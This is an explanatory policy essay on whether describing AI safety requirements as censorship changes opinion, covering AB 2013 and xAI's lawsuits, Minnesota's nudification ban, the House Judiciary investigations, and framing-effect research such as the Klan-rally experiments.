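# How calling AI safety rules censorship affects public and legislative support

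## What AI safety requirements ask for and how opinions about them are measured

AI safety requirements are legal duties on the developers or users of artificial intelligence, meant to reduce harm. Several US states have enacted them since 2024. Opponents often describe them as government censorship, because AI systems produce text and images and the First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. Supporters describe them as protection from fraud or danger. Political scientists call such descriptions frames and have spent decades measuring how much a frame can change opinion about a policy.

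Assembly Bill 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, has been described in all three ways. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether any of it is copyrighted and whether it includes personal information.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law. According to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, the company objected that the law destroyed its trade secrets and compelled it to speak when it would rather not. xAI also argued that the law "indirectly attempts to influence the viewpoints espoused by xAI's models", which is the censorship charge in substance if not in name. District Judge Jesus Bernal rejected that reading in March 2026, at least for the time being. He found nothing in the text to indicate a plan to "regulate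 or censor models"; The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the passage.

California describes the law as consumer protection. Attorney General Rob Bonta argued on appeal that the summaries contain facts that "will help consumers decide" whether to use a system, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups, likened the summary to an ingredient label. This is a milder version of the fraud description, because the concern is more that buyers cannot tell what is in the product than that sellers lie about it. The coalition also defends the law as protection from danger. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight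 Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), its reasons include public health and preventing child sexual exploitation, since some training datasets have contained child sexual abuse material.

Each description is partly accurate, because the law makes a company publish information it would rather keep private and gives buyers facts they would otherwise lack. Not all free-speech arguments are against the law. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports it in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) on the ground that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. An appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not ruled by November 28, so the duty to publish still applies, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

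The text of the law stays the same whichever description a voter or legislator hears. The question is whether the description changes support for the rule, how long any change lasts, and whether legislators act differently because of the description.

### Four kinds of requirement

The answer may depend on the rule, since "censorship" is a more natural word for some requirements than for others.

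Disclosure rules require companies to publish or report information, and AB 2013 is a current example. Another common disclosure rule requires developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, to publish a plan for preventing severe harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state, European and voluntary schemes and found this requirement in all of them.

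Testing and reporting duties require a company to look for dangers in its own systems and tell officials what it finds. A law Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). These duties overlap with disclosure, the first kind, because they include reports to an agency. Audits are the part that companies have resisted. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois audit requirement goes well beyond the laws of California and New York. According to CSIS, legislators in both of those states wrote mandatory outside audits or evaluations into their bills and then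 removed them.

A duty of care sets a standard of conduct and lets the company decide how to meet it. The best-known example was Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in matters such as hiring and lending. Its main provisions were due to take effect on June 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). In May 2026, before they took effect, the state replaced them with a narrower law that relies mostly on notices to consumers and takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Duties of care remain in laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems for humanlike social conversation. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most states with such laws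 require operators to take reasonable measures to keep certain content from minors.

Output rules ban or shape what an AI system produces. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to block sexual content for minors.

Real statutes combine these kinds of requirements. According to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), SB 243 also requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, adopt protocols against content about suicide and self-harm, and send the state annual reports. Critics can therefore describe the law by its output rule and supporters by its crisis protocol, and both descriptions can be accurate.

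The free-speech objection also depends on the kind of rule. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), the free-speech advocacy group FIRE treats mandatory labels and disclaimers as compelled speech, which is speech that the government forces someone to make. It makes a stronger charge against limits on chatbots, saying that they "censor lawful expression". It also warns that broad liability gives developers a reason to suppress lawful outputs, an objection that would also apply to duties of care. FIRE accepts that fraud can be a legitimate target for legislators, though it thinks existing law already covers most of it. Two respondents who give the same answer to a survey question about "AI safety rules" in general may therefore have different rules in mind.

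### Frames, cues and counter-frames

A frame is a description that stresses one consideration in an issue and so suggests what the issue is about. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) quoted seven definitions then in use and sorted them into those about frames in communication, the words and images a speaker chooses, and those about frames in thought, what a person sees as relevant. Someone may hear AB 2013 called censorship, which is a frame in communication, and still think of it as a consumer matter. The frame has an effect only if it changes the listener's own view of the issue.

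Druckman also distinguished equivalency frames from emphasis frames. Equivalency frames state the same fact in different ways, such as describing meat as 97% fat-free or as 3% fat. In the standard demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of this group, 72% chose the certain program. A second group read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one program and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program.

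Emphasis frames stress different considerations, each of which may be relevant. In work by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault that Druckman describes, people tended to support more government spending on the poor when the question presented it as a way for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presented it as a cause of higher taxes. Since spending can do both, people whose answers change with the question have shifted attention between two real consequences, which is more defensible than what the disease respondents did. Druckman's example of an emphasis frame that comes closest to the dispute over AI is a Ku Klux Klan rally that people judge as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

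Descriptions of AI safety requirements as "censorship" or "protection from fraud" are emphasis frames. Applied to AB 2013, they draw attention to different considerations rather than stating the same fact in different words. The censorship frame usually also includes a factual claim, that the rule gives the government control over speech. This claim is easier to defend for a ban on certain outputs than for a required summary of training data. If support drops after people read the frame, they may have given free speech more weight, or they may have come to believe something about the rule that its text does not support. Information about the text could correct that belief but would do little to change the weight people give free speech.

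A frame can also change people's reasons for a position without changing the position itself. Druckman cites research by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under two different frames. When the frame presented the policy as an undeserved advantage, racial prejudice explained much of the opposition. When the frame presented it as reverse discrimination, opposition depended on how much people felt the policy threatened white Americans' interests. A study that recorded only support and opposition would not have detected this difference.

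An elite cue is a signal that a party, politician or other prominent figure supports or opposes a policy. It doesn't have to include a reason. For example, "the governor backs this bill" is a cue, while "this bill is censorship" is a frame. Outside experiments, people usually encounter cues and frames together because they often know who is speaking. If a study attributes the censorship charge to a well-known politician, researchers can't tell whether the argument or the politician's name caused any change in support unless the study also tests each alone.

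A counter-frame is a frame offered to oppose an earlier or simultaneous one. In the AB 2013 litigation, the comparison to an ingredient label is a counter-frame to xAI's account of the law.

### Polls and experiments

A framing effect is the difference in opinion between people randomly assigned to see different frames. Random assignment is the most important part of the design. Suppose a poll finds that people who have heard an AI rule called censorship support it less than people who have not. The word may have lowered their support, but it is at least as likely that they already disliked regulation and heard the word from politicians and news outlets they follow. Even with a larger sample, the poll could not distinguish these explanations, because it did not randomly assign who heard the word.

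If an experiment randomly assigns 500 people to read a description of a rule as censorship and another 500 to read a neutral description, the two groups will on average have the same politics, ages and prior views. A gap in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the description. How large the gap must be depends on the number of participants. With 500 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin of error on the gap is about six percentage points in either direction. Reducing it to two points takes about 4,800 people per group. A small study that finds "no effect" may therefore have had too few participants to detect a modest one.

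Another weakness of a single poll is that its result depends on the wording. In surveys from the mid-1970s that Druckman cites, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Question order also matters. Only 36% agreed that the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it, but 73% agreed when a question about letting American reporters into Russia came first, presumably because that question reminded people to be even-handed. A poll that reports 70% support for an AI rule has therefore measured support for the rule as that pollster described it. Polls are still useful for showing where opinion stands and, if the wording stays fixed, how it changes over the years.

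Researchers report framing effects in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 60% of one group supports a rule and 54% of the other does, the effect is six points, not 6%, because 54 is 10% less than 60. Many studies instead ask for answers on a scale, such as from 1 for strong opposition to 7 for strong support, and report the effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If it is 1.8 on that scale and the censorship frame lowers the average answer by 0.36, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

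When opinion is evenly split, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to a change in support of about four percentage points. When 80% of people already support a rule, the same shift changes support by only about three points, because fewer people are near the line between support and opposition.

Experiments also have limits. Participants read the frame because researchers show it to them, whereas most people may never come across a given argument about an AI bill. An average can hide opposite movements, for instance if the frame makes Republicans more hostile to a rule and Democrats more favourable. A more basic limit is that no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned the censorship frame to an AI safety requirement. The available evidence comes from experiments on other speech disputes and from experiments on AI that tested other descriptions.

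### Four outcomes

Framing experiments nearly always measure whether a person supports or opposes a rule. People who cite these experiments often extend the results to claims about three other things.

How much a person cares about a rule can change while their opinion of it stays the same. Someone who has always mildly opposed a disclosure law may start to care about it after hearing it called censorship, and asking only about support will not reveal the change. People also sometimes change their survey answers without coming to care more about the issue.

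How people vote depends on their opinion of an issue, how important it is to them, and everything else at stake in the election. If a frame turned 6 in every 100 voters against a rule, and one in 20 of those let the issue decide their vote, three votes in every thousand would change. That is enough to matter in a very close race but too few to notice in most.

Legislators' actions are even further removed from public opinion, because legislators respond to companies, courts, colleagues and governors as well as voters. When Colorado dropped its duty of care, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to complaints about complexity, industry pushback and a lawsuit by xAI, but not to a shift in public opinion. The replacement bill passed both chambers by overwhelming majorities.

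The Illinois House unanimously approved an AI testing and audit bill in May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). The bill's sponsor spoke of a responsibility to confront "catastrophic risks" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*), clearly describing the rule as protection from danger. The vote doesn't show whether this description increased support, because every House member could have heard it and there is no comparable vote in which the sponsor described the bill differently.

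## What the censorship frame claims and where it came from

People who call AI safety requirements censorship make three claims, sometimes in the same speech. They say that output rules let officials decide what an AI system may say, that disclosure rules force companies to speak, and that officials can privately pressure companies into suppressing lawful content. A listener can't tell from the word "censorship" which claim the speaker means. The distinction matters because the evidence and the law differ for each claim.

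The censorship frame predates AI safety rules. It grew out of a dispute over social media, in which Republicans accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In 2023 House Republicans set up a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government to investigate such complaints. A year later Greg Lukianoff, the head of FIRE, made a similar argument about AI to the subcommittee.

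### From a House hearing to the White House

In *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, Lukianoff (2024) warned that a "regulatory panic" could leave a few Americans deciding which speech, ideas and questions everyone else may have, in the name of "safety" or "alignment" (the effort to make AI systems act on human values). His main argument was that people get closer to the truth slowly, as many of them test claims independently, so a rule about which answers AI may give would harm the search for truth as well as the speakers it silenced. He also expected heavy regulation to favour a handful of existing companies, which would concentrate the production of knowledge.

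Lukianoff's testimony was a forecast, since none of his examples of government overreach was a requirement on AI developers and Colorado's AI law was still three months away. His examples were a New York law about humiliating posts on websites, a Utah law on age verification for social media, and federal funding for AI tools that target speech such as microaggressions. He also complained that AI programs refuse to answer questions about prohibited topics, but he did not attribute those refusals to any law. His concern about who defines the terms is harder to dismiss. *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that nearly everyone favours safety and alignment in the abstract, but people disagree about what the words mean once a regulator has to apply them.

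In December 2024 the committee's Republican staff published a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, that turned the forecast into an accusation. In an op-ed, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, recalled an earlier staff report on National Science Foundation grants for AI tools that could moderate speech "at scale". She presented the December report as the next step, arguing that the government was now seeking control of AI itself.

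The report also counts government testing of AI models before their release as part of the problem. In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before the public had them. It is reasonable to worry about this, because an official who sees a model early, and whose colleagues may later regulate the company, could ask for changes without the public knowing. But the companies signed voluntarily, and the institute had no legal power to stop a release. Its published test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run with its British counterpart, covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, not political opinions. Testing of this kind gives officials an opportunity to apply pressure, but to call it censorship, a critic would also need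 a case in which someone used that opportunity to suppress lawful content.

Jim Jordan, the committee's chairman, looked for such cases. On March 13, 2025, he wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for documents showing "how and to what extent" the executive branch had coerced them or colluded with them to censor. The wording implies that some censorship occurred, but the request suggests that the committee did not yet have enough evidence to show how much.

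Jordan later made the same charge against foreign governments. In November 2025 he subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's dealings with regulators in places such as the European Union, the UK and Brazil, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). He was concerned that companies would apply foreign limits on disinformation and harmful content to Americans as well. In March 2026 he wrote to ten technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that their subpoenas covered communications with "foreign censors", the term used in the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

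The executive branch took up the word "censorship" in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He gave no example, and the institute had never issued a binding rule. Under the statement, the renamed center is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which is close to what the old institute did with Claude. The administration therefore kept most of the testing that the House report had objected to, even though it rejected the word "safety."

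President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, focuses more on truth and bias than on free speech. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the chief threat to both. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) or similar documents. The order therefore contains a disclosure rule of its own, and it ties federal money to a model's output about race and sex. Its defenders can answer that any government may choose what it buys, and that the order itself states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But companies have good commercial reasons not to build one model for agencies and another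 for everyone else, so a condition on federal purchases may also affect what the public gets.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, does call for AI systems built with free expression in mind. It also recommends deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

An executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the argument to state law. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous. The list must include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, which puts the complaints about output and disclosure rules in legal form. The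 order also names preventing censorship as one aim of a future federal law, but its main complaint is the cost of complying with fifty different sets of rules. The only example it names is Colorado's law, which xAI challenged in court four months later. The order's objection is that this law might push a model toward false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups. That is mainly a claim about accuracy, and it becomes a claim about censorship only if the accurate answer is protected speech that the state is preventing.

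In the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House asks Congress, under a heading on preventing censorship, to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also asks for a way for people to seek redress when agencies try. The White House separately requests preemption, a federal law that would block state AI rules, and justifies it mostly by the burden of inconsistent state laws. In its detailed requests to Congress, the administration therefore aimed the charge of censorship mainly at informal federal pressure rather than at state safety laws.

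By late 2026 the free-speech argument against state AI rules was mostly being decided in court. xAI brought the two most advanced cases. They test different claims, one about an output rule and the other about a disclosure rule.

### Output rules and the Minnesota case

The claim that officials will decide what AI may say most naturally fits laws that forbid a model to produce something because of its content. American courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts have not settled whether the output of an AI system is itself protected speech, but critics of output rules can also appeal to the speech rights of the people who write the software and the people who use it to make things. Lukianoff's testimony, for example, relies on the "freedom to code."

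The usual reply is that the First Amendment has never protected all speech. Governments may punish fraud, defamation, true threats and the sexual exploitation of children, so a rule that stops a machine from producing these takes away nothing a person was free to publish. The strength of this reply depends on how the rule is written. A ban on chatbot statements that deceive buyers about a price is close to ordinary fraud law. The reply is weaker for a ban on "harmful" or "biased" answers, because someone has to decide which answers are harmful, as in the situation Lukianoff described.

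Minnesota's HF 1606 is an output rule against a practice few people defend. It took effect on August 1, 2026 and bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed it unanimously, that all but one House member supported it, and that civil penalties can reach $500,000.

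xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes images, sued on July 27. It called the statute an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. Overbreadth is the argument that a law catches so much lawful expression along with the unlawful kind that a court should not enforce it at all. The argument is easiest to make about uses that hurt nobody, such as adults who alter pictures of themselves, and a court would have to decide how many of these the statute reaches and how much they matter beside its legitimate targets. Because the law applies to the companies that supply the tool, it also differs from a law that punishes a person for making or spreading a particular image. Minnesota's answer was about harm. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the state said it acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from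 products like Grok Imagine. xAI said the tool has rigorous protections against creating such images.

The district court did not decide the free-speech question. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order because xAI had asked for it nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. He reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would have moved sooner. On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the length of the case, mainly because of the same delay and the absence of irreparable harm (harm that a later ruling could not undo). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page by a lawyer who tracks these cases, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win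 on the merits.

xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals put the law on hold until it decides the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges who grant such orders normally consider the challenger's chance of success, so it is fair to infer that they thought the claim serious. It would be a mistake to read more into the order than that. The September refusal is no better as evidence that the censorship charge is wrong, since the judge based it mostly on xAI's timing.

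The Minnesota law differs from what most people would understand by officials deciding what AI may say. Its ban depends on a physical feature of an image, so no official has to judge whether an opinion is acceptable, and it does not favour one side of a political argument. Even if xAI wins and a court strikes the law down for reaching too far, it would still have little in common with Lukianoff's scenario, in which a small group of Americans chooses which ideas the public may see.

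### Disclosure rules and compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something faces a real constitutional objection, even though it removes no content from public view and "censorship" may at first seem like the wrong word for it. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak, so the government regulates a company's speech when it orders the company to publish information about its products.

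How much protection the company gets depends on the standard a court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards, and the same disclosure rule can have very different chances of being upheld under each.

| Standard | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech, outside commerce | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
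| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as statements about products for sale | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information in commerce | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Until fairly recently, courts reviewed most factual disclosure rules for businesses under *Zauderer* and upheld them. That changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices at crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that other required disclosures are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation in 2019 but later struck down warnings about the chemicals acrylamide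 and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the cancer risk.

Two further Ninth Circuit rulings bear directly on AI. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar content. It applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to address politically fraught topics in categories the state chose. The panel suggested that the state could still require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. The court also blocked a law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children, because the reports made businesses give opinions about what is harmful. The claim that disclosure is censorship had substance in that case, because a company that has to tell the state which of its content is harmful, and how it will reduce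 the harm, is under some pressure to remove it.

xAI tried to bring AB 2013, California's training-data law, within this line of cases. To support its charge that the state wanted to influence what models say, it quoted a phrase about exposing "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Judge Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from a labor federation's argument in support of the bill, and that neither the text nor any legislator had used it. The Volokh Conspiracy reprints his reasoning at length. He held that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people who are choosing between AI models information about what went into them. His example was a user who wants to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they think are politically slanted, he added, and consumers are entitled to do that.

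He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two commercial speech standards, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI's claim that the information has no value to consumers did not convince him, but he left open whether the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires. He also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that the statute is too vague, noting that the company had easily used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes another part of the order, where he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

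California therefore won the motion on an incomplete record, under a standard less favourable to the state than the one courts traditionally used. On appeal, xAI wants the court to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes that accepting this argument would call into question many proposed AI transparency requirements. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* identifies the frontier safety laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) as the most exposed to a broad ruling. In Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?*, supporters of AB 2013 call a win for xAI a "roadmap" for challenging every state transparency law.

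Civil-liberties groups disagree about compelled disclosure. FIRE objects to compelled labels, whereas the Knight Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to apply a relaxed standard of review to laws that promote the free flow of accurate information about commercial products, and said xAI had not shown an undue burden. Both groups are concerned with free expression, but FIRE gives more weight to the speaker's freedom from government interference, and the Knight Institute to the public's ability to learn how companies build the systems that now supply much of its information. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, adds that companies could become very hard to govern if the First Amendment let them withhold basic facts about their products.

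Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest predicting the outcome from the type of disclosure, since judges seem more cautious about making a company call its own product harmful than about making it tell users how the product works. They acknowledge that this is not a formal rule, but it fits a November 2026 Ninth Circuit decision on climate reporting. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to forecast its financial risk from climate change.

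On this reasoning, AB 2013 should be among the AI laws that are safer from legal challenge, since it covers details such as sources, dates and licences. The frontier safety laws are harder to judge. A duty to publish the safety plan a company already follows resembles a duty to publish existing moderation policies, which the Ninth Circuit panel seemed willing to allow. A duty to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, as defined by the state, is closer to the blocked reports on risks to children. The subject is less divisive than racism or abortion, but companies and scientists disagree about how likely such events are, and disagreement among scientists was enough to defeat the glyphosate warning.

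### Pressure without a rule

The claim about informal pressure is legally the best established of the three. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA because of its advocacy. Lawyers call such pressure jawboning. It troubles civil libertarians because there is no statute to challenge, and because a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to complain in public.

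It is hard to prove that officials coerced a company, because they are allowed to argue with companies, criticise them and ask them for things, and the line between persuasion and a threat depends on facts that outsiders seldom see. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court dismissed the main case about social media because the plaintiffs had not adequately connected the removal of their posts to pressure from officials. It did not rule on whether the pressure was lawful. Critics can therefore say that the question remains open, while defenders can say that years of litigation had not produced a strong enough link.

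An equivalent case about AI would need an official with some power over a developer, an explicit or implied threat, and a resulting change in a model's answers. Jordan's document requests are a sensible way to look for evidence of all three. However, the companies on his list have a stake in the outcome, and some may find it convenient to blame a previous administration for their own unpopular choices.

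If a Democratic administration's requests to reduce bias in AI models were censorship, as the House report contends, then a Republican administration's demand for neutral models deserves the same scrutiny. The July 2025 order is at least public, so companies and critics can read and contest it, which they cannot do with private requests. Worry about jawboning is likewise a weak reason to oppose a published safety statute, because a statute has a text, a legislative record and judges to review it, all of which xAI has used.

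### Which requirements the charge fits

The censorship charge fits best where a law restricts lawful expression in loose terms and lets officials decide what they mean, such as limits on what chatbots may tell adults about contested subjects. FIRE's objections are strongest there. A narrow output rule such as Minnesota's ban on fake nude images raises a serious question about drafting, but the charge is less apt because the state is regulating a specific injury to identifiable people. Some civil libertarians would reply that governments often start with the least sympathetic speaker, so courts should be strict about drafting even when nearly everyone dislikes the content. That is a good reason to litigate such laws carefully, but it doesn't make Minnesota's ban a step toward controlling opinion.

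Duties of care are harder to judge. FIRE's warning that liability leads developers to suppress lawful answers is plausible, since lawyers tend to advise caution and a company loses little when a model declines to answer. But the size of the effect would have to be measured, and it would depend on what the duty covers. A duty to prevent "harmful" conversation applies directly to speech, while one to prevent discrimination in hiring software applies to decisions about applicants. Colorado repealed its general duty before it took effect, so nobody could observe whether it would have led developers to block lawful answers.

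On their face, testing, audit and incident-reporting duties don't restrict a model's lawful answers. A report sent to a state agency within 72 hours, saying that a model helped someone attack a computer network, records an event. Critics can still argue that a state could define "incident" broadly enough to include offensive speech, and that regular reports give an agency more opportunities to pressure a company. Reading the statute's definition is the way to check the first argument. The second is a form of the jawboning argument and needs the same proof.

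The censorship charge fits factual disclosure rules worst. AB 2013 doesn't prevent users from getting any answer, and the only judge to rule on it so far found no sign of a plan to influence outputs. The company's objection to speaking against its will is still a legitimate constitutional claim. A federal judge thought it might eventually succeed, and the Ninth Circuit may yet agree with it. "Compelled speech" describes that objection accurately, whereas "censorship" suggests suppression, and it is difficult to say what the state suppresses by requiring a training-data summary.

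## How a free-speech frame changes an opinion

The experiments closest to the censorship charge concern a Ku Klux Klan rally. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed participants one of two local news stories about the rally. One presented it as a free-speech issue, and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan, which in political science means more willingness to let it speak and assemble, even if they detested it.

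Two news stories can differ in ways unrelated to the frame, such as a more sympathetic interview or more alarming footage. These differences are a less likely explanation because the researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, which delivered the frames through a simulated electronic news service.

The first experiment compared the two frames with each other, with no neutral story. It shows that the choice between them matters, but not whether the free-speech story raised tolerance, the public-order story lowered it, or both. A study that compared "censorship" with "protection from fraud" as descriptions of an AI rule would have the same problem. If support were ten points lower under the censorship frame, the fraud frame might have produced the whole gap by raising support. To measure how much the word "censorship" lowers support for a bill, researchers would need a third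 group that read only a plain summary.

### Importance, accessibility and new information

A free-speech story might change opinions simply by bringing free speech to mind. According to what psychologists call the accessibility account, people answer a question using the ideas they recall most easily, and an idea they have just heard is easy to recall. Researchers often measure accessibility by timing how quickly people respond to words connected with the idea. Reminders sometimes change answers, as in the poll about Communist reporters.

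In the Klan experiments, however, Nelson and colleagues found that the frames changed how important participants considered public order, but did not affect how easily free speech or public order came to mind.

It is a little surprising that the importance people gave to public order changed, since one would expect a free-speech story to make them care more about free speech. Perhaps Americans already value free speech so highly that a news story can hardly make them value it more. If that also holds for AI, opponents who call a safety requirement censorship may gain more by making the danger seem less pressing than by making free speech seem more important.

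A frame that changes how much importance people give to an idea also differs from ordinary persuasion, which gives them new information about the rule. New information should have the most effect on people who know least. A change in importance requires people to hold the relevant ideas already, so well-informed people may respond to it as much as less-informed people do.

The accounts can be combined. According to *Value Poaching* (Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues, 2015), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe framing as a sequence. A person must have a consideration stored in memory, it must come to mind, and the person may then consciously weigh it against others. On this view, a consideration must be accessible before a person can weigh it, and a frame can fail at any step.

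For AI rules, the sequence could fail at the first step. People understand that someone addressing a rally is exercising free speech, but many have probably never considered whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech, or whether a required summary of datasets involves free expression. For them, the word "censorship" would introduce the idea that free speech is at stake as well as emphasize it. Any effect would then be partly persuasion, and would depend on whether they believed the rules were censorship.

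### The weighing model

Psychologists often write the importance account as a weighted sum:

A = Σ (v × w)

A person's overall attitude to a policy, A, is the sum of v × w over all considerations, where v is how good or bad the policy looks on a consideration and w is how much that consideration counts. New information changes v, while the frames in the Klan experiments changed w.

The numbers in this example are invented. A voter scores a disclosure rule at +2 on safety, which here includes protection from fraud, and at −2 on speech. Zero is neutral, and the weights on safety and speech add up to 1.

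| What the voter has heard | Weight on safety | Weight on speech | Overall attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain description | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 − 0.6 = +0.8 |
| The censorship frame | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| The fraud frame | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 − 0.4 = +1.2 |

The voter's beliefs about the rule are the same in every row. The censorship frame moves 0.2 of the weight from safety to speech, which is enough to leave a mild supporter with no preference.

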